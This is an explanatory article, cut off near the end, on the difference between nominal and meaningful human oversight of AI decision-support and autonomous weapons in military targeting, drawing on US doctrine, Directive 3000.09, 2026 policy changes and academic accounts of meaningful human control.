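# Nominal and meaningful human oversight of AI-supported military decisions

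## What counts as human oversight of a military AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means supervision by at least one person, usually with the authority to influence what the system does or to deal with its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly this definition, drawing mostly on civilian examples such as hiring and medicine. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, to propose targets and, in some weapons, to find and attack them. They often answer worries about these uses by saying that a person makes the final decision. How reassuring that is depends on what the person knows and what happens if they say no.

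### Systems that recommend and systems that attack

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. It may find patterns in large amounts of data or forecast how a situation will develop. US forces, for example, use the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, to combine intelligence and to propose and manage targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The international debate began with autonomous weapons. But Bode (2025) points out in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about the use of force far more broadly.

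Specialists describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the steps from detecting something to acting on it. A person *in* the loop approves each action, as when software recommends a target and a commander decides whether to strike it. A person *on* the loop monitors the system and can intervene. Bode's example is the Crotale, a French air defence system that detects and tracks threats automatically and gives its operator a short time to override the sensor that the software has picked. When people are *off* the loop, no one takes part after someone has activated the system. The Harpy drone can work this way. It circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it and explodes.

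More than one of these labels can apply to the same machine, which may have a person in the loop one day and nobody the next. According to a United Nations panel of experts, fighters on the Libyan government's side sent the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, against militias in March 2020 with nobody supervising it. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs every mission. But Bode notes that before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

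What counts as human oversight also depends on how one defines the system's task. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price use an elevator as an example. If its task is to move between floors on request, no human is in the loop, since elevator operators are long gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions.

### From an intelligence report to a strike

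In targeting, approval comes late in a long process. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides that process into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the attack. The phases may overlap, so the process is easier to understand by following a single target, such as a warehouse that analysts suspect holds rockets.

The warehouse probably starts as an entry in one of the databases of possible targets that US regional commands keep before hostilities begin. An electronic folder for each possible target holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war), Voss identifies three points at which decision-makers depend on intelligence. They must decide whether the warehouse is a military objective, whether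 the expected harm to civilians would be proportionate, and which precautions to take.

Nomination happens twice in the American procedure. Someone first nominates the warehouse for development, which means analysts research it and fill the folder. Once it has passed the checks described below, one of the commander's component forces, such as the air component, nominates it for attack within a set period.

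One of those checks is target vetting, in which intelligence agencies help to test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. It is separate from the decision to strike. Vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine, and the commander starts it for targets that seem to carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. They add that the agencies' findings do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) does not cover vetting, which it leaves to each member state.

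The next step is validation, in which a board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use force). The commander's legal adviser advises on all of this but does not make the decision. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. A school missing from that list already lacks one of its protections before any commander considers a strike.

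Component forces' nominations then go into a draft list in order of priority, which the joint force commander or a delegate approves. This approval can therefore be a signature on a list of many targets, though the public may picture it as a judgement about one building. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. Crews plan and carry out the strike, and staff afterwards assess what it achieved.

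This process is called deliberate targeting and is used for targets that planners know about in advance. For unexpected targets, staff use dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply, but the target folder may hold less detail when the weapon is released.

AI can be used at almost any of these steps, and Bode expects armed forces to use it at several of them at once. The approving officer may then see a recommendation from one tool that relies on a second tool's analysis of the intelligence. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argues for this reason that any analysis of human control should start from the targeting process, and complains that people know too little about it. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, maps critical decisions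 at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Decisions at each level may influence those at the others.

### Choices made before anyone sees a screen

The targeting cycle starts with tools that already exist, and people made those too. They chose the design, picked the training data and framed the question that the software answers. "It's humans all the way down," as Crootof and colleagues put it. The lifecycle of a system is the run of stages over which people make such choices:

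- Acquisition: officials decide whether to have a tool that proposes targets at all, and what it is for.
- Design: engineers choose the data, the score above which a proposal appears, and what the screen displays beside it.
- Testing: testers choose the conditions for the trials and the error rate they will accept. A state may also carry out a weapons review, the legal check it makes before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare.
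- Fielding: commanders decide who gets the system, how much training they receive and how many proposals each person must handle.
- Use: staff feed in intelligence, and officers accept or reject what comes out.
- Updating: someone refreshes the data and alters the software, or neglects to.
- Withdrawal: someone with the power to do so takes the system out of service.

Before a proposal reaches the approving officer, it has cleared a threshold that an engineer set, using records that may be out of date. The officer can reject the proposal but cannot correct for information that the software never displayed.

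A naval accident involving a steering system, not AI targeting, shows how much an early choice can matter. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised it was the wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

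Rules can also miss these earlier choices. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that any regulatory definition of autonomous weapons should focus on the functions of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build, train and use target-recommendation systems, even though those systems can have lethal effects.

### Nominal oversight and real authority

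Oversight is nominal when a person is formally involved in a decision but cannot change the outcome because they lack information, time, skill or the power to refuse. A person has real authority when they can understand a decision, refuse or change it, and be held to account for it. Diplomats and scholars also use the term "meaningful human control" for the requirement that human involvement be substantial enough to guide the outcome and justify holding people responsible for it.

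The phrase "human in the loop" can describe either nominal oversight or real authority. Crootof and colleagues define it to include someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions, because lawmakers tend to use it that way. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes a system sound safe because a human is somewhere near it. They separate an information loop, in which a person only learns what is going on, from a control loop, in which the person's response changes what happens next. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

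Sterz and colleagues argue for a finer test, under which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (adequate knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. In a hypothetical case, two officers, Adler and Brandt, work at different headquarters. The same software proposes the same warehouse to both, and both press the same button to approve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Adler has it, because her refusal takes the warehouse off the night's list. If Brandt refuses, the proposal passes to another desk where staff approve whatever arrives, and the strike goes ahead on time. Sterz and colleagues call a refusal like Brandt's a pseudo-option, and compare it to a stop button that does not work. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production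 line. An officer who can stop a strike therefore has causal power even if refusing may harm their career.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. Adler can open the target folder, see that the latest photograph is four years old, and call the analyst. Brandt has only a set of coordinates and a confidence score, and twenty seconds to decide.

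Self-control is the capacity to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Brandt is in the fourteenth hour of his shift, and severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce risks while giving other interests their due. If Adler's superiors also rated her on how many strikes she approves, she would have a reason not to look too hard at the photograph. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after every override may also let doubtful outputs through. Designers have the least control over this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of screens and jobs, concedes that designers may not be able to stop an overseer with bad intentions, though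 satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

In Sterz and colleagues' account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The log holds the same entry for both officers, but if that account is right, Brandt is a useless safeguard and is also not morally responsible for preventing the strike, at least at the moment he presses the button. He may still be to blame for taking the post if he knew how the desk worked.

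Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these two. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but don't specify how much a given setting requires, which is a large gap where lives are at stake. Their conditions do show why a partial repair may achieve little. If Brandt's refusal could stop a strike but he still had only the score and twenty seconds, he would have no means of telling which strike to stop.

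It also matters whose control is in question. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a general may well control a campaign in which Brandt controls nothing. People without a real choice seem to sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. These findings concern feelings about responsibility, though, and people can be wrong to feel blameless.

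### What the person is there for

Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Institutions also put people in the loop for other reasons, which they seldom state. Crootof and colleagues list nine, four of which matter most for military decisions.

Correcting errors is the most obvious role for a human overseer. In Michigan, a state computer system accused people of benefit fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the accusations were wrong. If the two sets of cases were comparable, the reviewers helped considerably but still missed many mistakes. One likely reason human reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence.

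A person may also be there to bear responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", blamed for something they could not influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns about scapegoating, because such arrangements often fail in ways the human cannot control.

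The argument from dignity is that letting a machine decide about someone's life reduces that person to data. In the strong version, the presence of a human decision-maker is enough to show respect. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human must do something useful for the person affected, such as taking individual circumstances into account. The argument does not apply to a system that shoots down missiles, because its targets are not people.

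Sometimes the purpose of human oversight is simply to slow a process down. For instance, regulators could require a person to approve each stock exchange trade because people are slower than computers.

The remaining five reasons are to take over when a system breaks down, to give reasons for its decisions, to serve as a token that somebody has done something, to preserve jobs, and to help users deal with the machine. One person may serve several purposes at once, but each calls for different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining decisions requires only insight into how the software reached them. A liability sponge need only be present, so Brandt would be sufficient. A deliberate, sceptical reviewer is well suited to slowing down a list of planned strikes, but would be dangerous in charge of a ship's missile defence, where there may be only seconds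 to act. Bode therefore wants states to specify which purpose each person serves throughout the system's lifecycle, including at the point of use.

"Responsibility" also has several meanings. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, given what they knew and could affect. Criminal responsibility is an individual's liability to punishment for an offence proved in court. Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. State responsibility is a country's duty under international law to answer for wrongful acts attributable to it, including those of its armed forces. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their moral account as a model for the law, so even if Brandt is not morally to blame, his legal position is a separate question, as is the legal position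 of the people who designed his desk.

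## The view that a commander's final decision is enough

One response to the problem of Brandt's desk is that armed forces dealt with it long before AI. A commander has the authority to approve a strike, is responsible for the result, and has always relied on other people's work to decide. On this view, software that proposes a warehouse as a target is one more staff product, and the commander's final decision is enough.

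### The chain of command

The Trump administration relies on this idea in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum attributes public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, interpret this as placing accountability for AI within that chain rather than with outside regulators. But the memorandum's paragraph on accountability makes commanders at every level answerable for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention strikes.

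One argument for trusting the commander is that commanders like Adler have always had to decide without being able to check everything. When she approves the warehouse as a target, she accepts an analyst's reading of a photograph, a specialist's estimate of the blast and a lawyer's advice, none of which she has time to redo. Much of her training is in judging how far to trust a thinly supported report, when to send it back and when waiting is the greater risk. American doctrine already treats the intelligence agencies' findings about a target as advice.

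The commander's legal duties also stay the same when the report comes from a program. She must still make the same judgements about the target and the civilians near it, and she may still face command responsibility for her subordinates' crimes.

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, makes a version of this argument in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He accepts AI that supports the kill chain, the process of identifying and striking a target, but worries about AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, wording that closely follows Pentagon policy.

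### What officials have promised

In April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, calling it a decision for a president (Good Morning America, 2026). A president could not literally make every such decision in a campaign with thousands of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, whose forces fought Iran in 2026, has also promised that humans will always make the final decisions, according to *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

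*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects statements from several other officials who have been less categorical. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, which would let machines act at "the speed of relevance" while people kept the ethical and moral decisions. A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that people could still be in the loop each time a machine makes a decision.

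These officials had different systems in mind, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. A crew defending a base against drones may have seconds to decide, while a planning staff may have a week. But what Trump promised in an interview isn't a rule, and the written policy requires less than he promised.

### Directive 3000.09

The main written policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, has published an annotated guide to the 2023 version, the first major update. The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines terms such as "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate".

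The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this wording requires neither manual control of the weapon nor a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The primer adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

The vagueness has a reasonable defence, because a ship under missile attack and a planned strike on a warehouse call for different amounts of human judgement, and a single rule would probably suit one of them badly. But the word "appropriate" also gives an outsider no standard for judging whether Brandt's twenty seconds were enough.

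The Department of Defense's directive is much more specific about procedure. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

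At the first review the officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it has to break off or ask the operator for more input. Before fielding, the officials check that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that lawyers have completed a legal review. They also check that someone will watch for changes in the data, the surroundings or the weapon's use that could make it fail. An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process if there is an urgent military need.

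The largest exemption from the senior review is for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The department also exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

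Mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether, as does any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. This last exclusion is the one that matters for tools that recommend targets. If the software is part of a weapon, for instance because it points out possible targets to a missile crew, the directive covers the weapon as semi-autonomous. If it runs on a headquarters screen and proposes the warehouse to Adler, it is normally not a weapon system at all. Four examples show roughly how the rules work out:

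| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software proposes a warehouse and an officer decides | Usually not | No |
| A missile homes in on a tank formation that an operator selected | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | Yes, as autonomous | No, because it is defensive |
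| A drone searches an area and attacks any radar it finds | Yes, as autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The directive's requirement that staff be able to audit and explain data sources would suit Adler well, but it applies to weapons. Under the department's 2020 AI principles, military AI in general should have auditable methods, but the principles don't include the directive's senior reviews. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, describes a regulatory gap around AI in target development.

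*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes to close part of the gap. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande observe that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, but people read the definition as if it were about drones and munitions. They want it to include the software that commands the munitions. It isn't clear that this would cover the tool on Adler's desk, because their definition still requires a system that acts without further intervention by an operator. However, they also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

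Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 version set up. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, asked about the process.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. In early December it was still unconfirmed whether the Pentagon had issued a new version.

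Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June about the dangers of a rushed revision. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Other decisions that year point towards wider use of AI and autonomy. In January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order closely fits the chain-of-command view because it lets the law and the military set the limits, rather than the supplier. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term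 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents, as relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Just as many people may still approve targets, but more of what reaches Adler's desk is likely to come from software, so more depends on what she can do with it.

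### Speed, accuracy and adversaries

Supporters of AI in targeting often begin with the amount of information to be processed. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command had been "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts to process it. He favours AI in target selection for that reason. A commander who refuses the software still has to decide, but later or with less information.

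The war with Iran showed how fast a campaign that uses AI tools can move. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Central Command figures reported in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The average of one target every 86 seconds is not the time taken to approve each strike, because many people work in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. By April the total had passed 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), and AI tools had helped to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgement remained central to targeting throughout. By March every US combatant command was using the Maven Smart System,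 according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A related but separate argument is about accuracy. According to the White House memorandum, AI enables precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. For example, software might find, in a report that Votel's analysts never got to, that families have moved in beside the warehouse. Adler could then cancel the strike or choose a smaller weapon. This would also help her meet her legal duty to take precautions.

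But the figures from Iran measure how many targets the forces hit, not how many they identified correctly, and the campaign included the strike on a school in Minab. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute treats it as an open question whether AI can make the Army's targeting faster and more reliable while preserving accountability. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who pressed for an investigation into a deadly 2019 American strike in Syria, told Task & Purpose that good data, robust validation and human oversight are all essential.

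Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, formerly of Army Futures Command, told the same outlet that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, giving the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Bondar and Mande similarly argue in CSIS's paper that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. But their evidence on Russia's progress is inconsistent. They write in one passage that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, and in another that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest.

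The adversary argument is also awkward for people who want the commander to keep the final decision. If a rival gains an advantage because nobody has to approve its attacks, requiring an American commander's approval contributes to the American disadvantage. Bondar and Mande seem to accept this, since they expect people to move "eventually onto the loop rather than in it". Anyone who uses the argument to justify AI recommendations but wants a person to approve every strike needs a further reason to keep that approval. Deptula's distinction between supporting and controlling the kill chain might provide one, but it does not account for a faster enemy.

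### Who controls the options

The main objection to this view is that a commander can have complete authority over the final decision but little influence over the steps before it. Suppose the software ranks 400 possible targets and displays the top 40. The commander can reject the warehouse at number 12, but she can't choose a better target at number 41 because she doesn't know it exists. Someone else chose the data behind the ranking, and the campaign plan sets how many targets she must review by morning.

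*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, warns that when people and machines work together at different paces, technology may drive human decisions instead of enabling them, even with tight guardrails. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics similarly warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the trade-off is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", or whether one can risk not doing so.

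Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains why the comparison with older tools may fail. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a person's earlier decision about what to hit, whereas targeting software generates its own assessment faster than anyone can question it. Summers adds that a lawful strike can still be unwise. In British doctrine, a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. A strike might kill an enemy commander but lose the force the local community's cooperation, and no fixed rule settles whether that is worth it. Summers concludes that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon it.

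Treating software as a staff product also has weaknesses. Adler can ask an analyst how sure they are, and a good analyst will mention a doubt without being asked. A fault in software that every command uses could appear in all their folders at once, while a careless analyst spoils only a few.

Defenders of the commander's role reasonably reply that commanders can demand better staff work. A general who receives sloppy folders sends them back and, if they don't improve, replaces the person responsible. The general could also require the screen to show the date of every photograph, refuse any proposal that rests on a single source, or cut the number of targets per shift. CSET recommends that the combatant commands have teams to help with data and evaluation, and that other units learn from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. The Cove,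 the Australian Army's professional development site, has published draft procedures that units could adapt without waiting for formal doctrine.

This reply answers much of the objection when the commander is senior, knows what to ask for and has time to slow down. But those demands all concern the data, the design or the pace, so the reply works only if the commander has authority over them. Brandt is too junior to change what the screen displays and can only approve or refuse what appears on it.

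## The view that the person who decides must have real control at that moment

A stricter view is that Brandt's approval counts only if he can judge the proposal and stop the strike when the proposal reaches him. Formal authority isn't enough, and neither is a general's control over the wider campaign. People who hold this view usually say they want "meaningful human control", a phrase first used to criticize British policy.

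### From a British campaign to the United Nations

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". However, a 2011 British military doctrine note described going from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on them without human approval as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the law of war and met the rules of engagement.

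Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British group that works for legal controls on weapons, pointed out the conflict. Someone always sets a few limits for a mission, even with a fully autonomous weapon, so a bare promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, with at least these requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why anyone or anything suggested this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do both immediately and later.
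- Action: a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Brandt takes the action, and his name in the log may make him accountable, but he has almost none of the information. Article 36 (2015) later said more bluntly that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

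The idea reached the United Nations within weeks. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. He also asked states to suspend the production and purchase of such weapons. Diplomats then discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that some states there endorsed a requirement of meaningful human control, and most delegations at least stressed the importance of human control.

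As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that speakers might now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A general could easily control a weapon system without controlling each attack. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* therefore insisted on control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". Some governments preferred other words. The American directive refers to "appropriate" levels of judgement, and Britain settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", which Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed as a line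 of some sort but criticised for lack of detail.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to define "meaningful human control" is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. A person whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while someone outside needs help doesn't meet the first requirement, because they see a strong reason to act and can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon or a piece of software as part of such a process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

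The first is tracking. The whole system, people included, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For the warehouse, it comes to this:

- If the warehouse held rockets, the software would report rockets.
- If it did not hold rockets, the software would not report them.
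- If the commander's reasons changed, for example because families had moved in next door, what the system does would change to match.

A correct answer is not enough to show real control, because the software may have reached it for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. Targeting software might similarly learn to treat lorries at night as a sign of rockets. It would then identify the warehouse correctly but also mistake a bakery with lorries outside at night for a rocket store.

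The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

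A recommendation to strike the warehouse can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose first that the software can distinguish rocket stores from bakeries and withdraws a proposal when families move in. Its engineers know that it becomes unreliable in dense cities, but they consider strikes the commander's responsibility. Adler knows that she will answer for the strike, but she has had little training and thinks the software works anywhere. The recommendation meets the tracking condition, and the strike may well be justified. It fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a similar division between programmers and commanders as their example of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable.

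Now suppose the software reacts only to night-time lorries. Adler knows this from studying it and accepts that people will blame her for its mistakes. She approves the warehouse without any other check because her headquarters wants the list by morning. Tracing succeeds because she can be held responsible, but tracking fails because she would also have approved a bakery that lorries visited at night. If she had telephoned an analyst who knew what was in the building, tracking might have succeeded.

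The account also applies to Brandt, who can't do much once a proposal is on his screen. Van den Hoven argues that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. If Brandt had asked where the scores came from and nobody could tell him, the responsibility would probably lie with the people who built the desk.

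A person can be in control and still behave badly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, for example, can satisfy both conditions for control, and is culpable for that reason.

Neither condition strictly requires a decision at the last moment, which is awkward for the view in this section. Peter Asaro wants a person to decide on each attack close to the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, and accept that control can work at a distance in space and time. But they doubt that following today's targeting procedures is enough, because a general would have to judge, among other things, how well the software resists tampering and whether staff could switch it off in time. Tracking supports a last-minute decision only with the added premise that the relevant facts keep changing. For example, families can move in beside the warehouse on the day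 of the strike, and a person must notice them if the software can't detect the change.

### When there is too little time

Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons, but its first requirement already covered the reason for suggesting a target. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend the whole idea to decision-support systems. A person always makes the final decision with these systems, but the paper argues that a person who lacks the conditions to catch a failure provides only a façade of control. It also describes two ways in which time runs short.

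Leaders have little time to respond to a nuclear warning because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI hope that it will detect launches faster and leave leaders more time to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt this. Even if the software is right on average, officers cannot tell from its record whether a particular alarm is a rare mistake. AI can also make perceptual errors that no human would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. With so much at stake, officers would have to spend time checking the alarm. If the software saved four minutes and the extra checks took six, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

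Those minutes are invented, and Amoroso and colleagues do not measure real ones. Officers also have to check warnings from existing sensors, so only the additional checking that AI requires counts against it. Still, faster detection does not necessarily give them more time to decide. A mistake could lead a state to use force in response to an attack that never happened.

Their second case is Gaza, where they argue that superiors created the shortage. They rely on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call about Israeli systems called Habsora (or Gospel), Lavender and Where's Daddy. Anonymous military sources told the magazines that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. People still had to approve the targets. One source compared the work to a factory and complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another described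 spending about 20 seconds, as long as Brandt gets, on each person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male. According to the same reporting, Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice broke the legal duty to take precautions. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of press reports that cite unnamed sources. The distinction between the two shortages holds even if some details are wrong, and it matters for what to do, because a headquarters that wants 100 targets a day can ask for fewer, while nobody can slow down a missile.

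Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive to agree with the machine. An officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will take the blame, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software. The recommendation is also already on the screen, while the reasons against it take effort to find.

Their proposed standard adapts a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether what the software reports is true, form a considered judgement about its advice, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter out what they don't trust. They propose three remedies:

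- Designers should fit the software to human limits, slow it down at high-stakes decisions and flag moments when users may be relying on it too much.
- Armed forces should state who is responsible for what, from design through to use.
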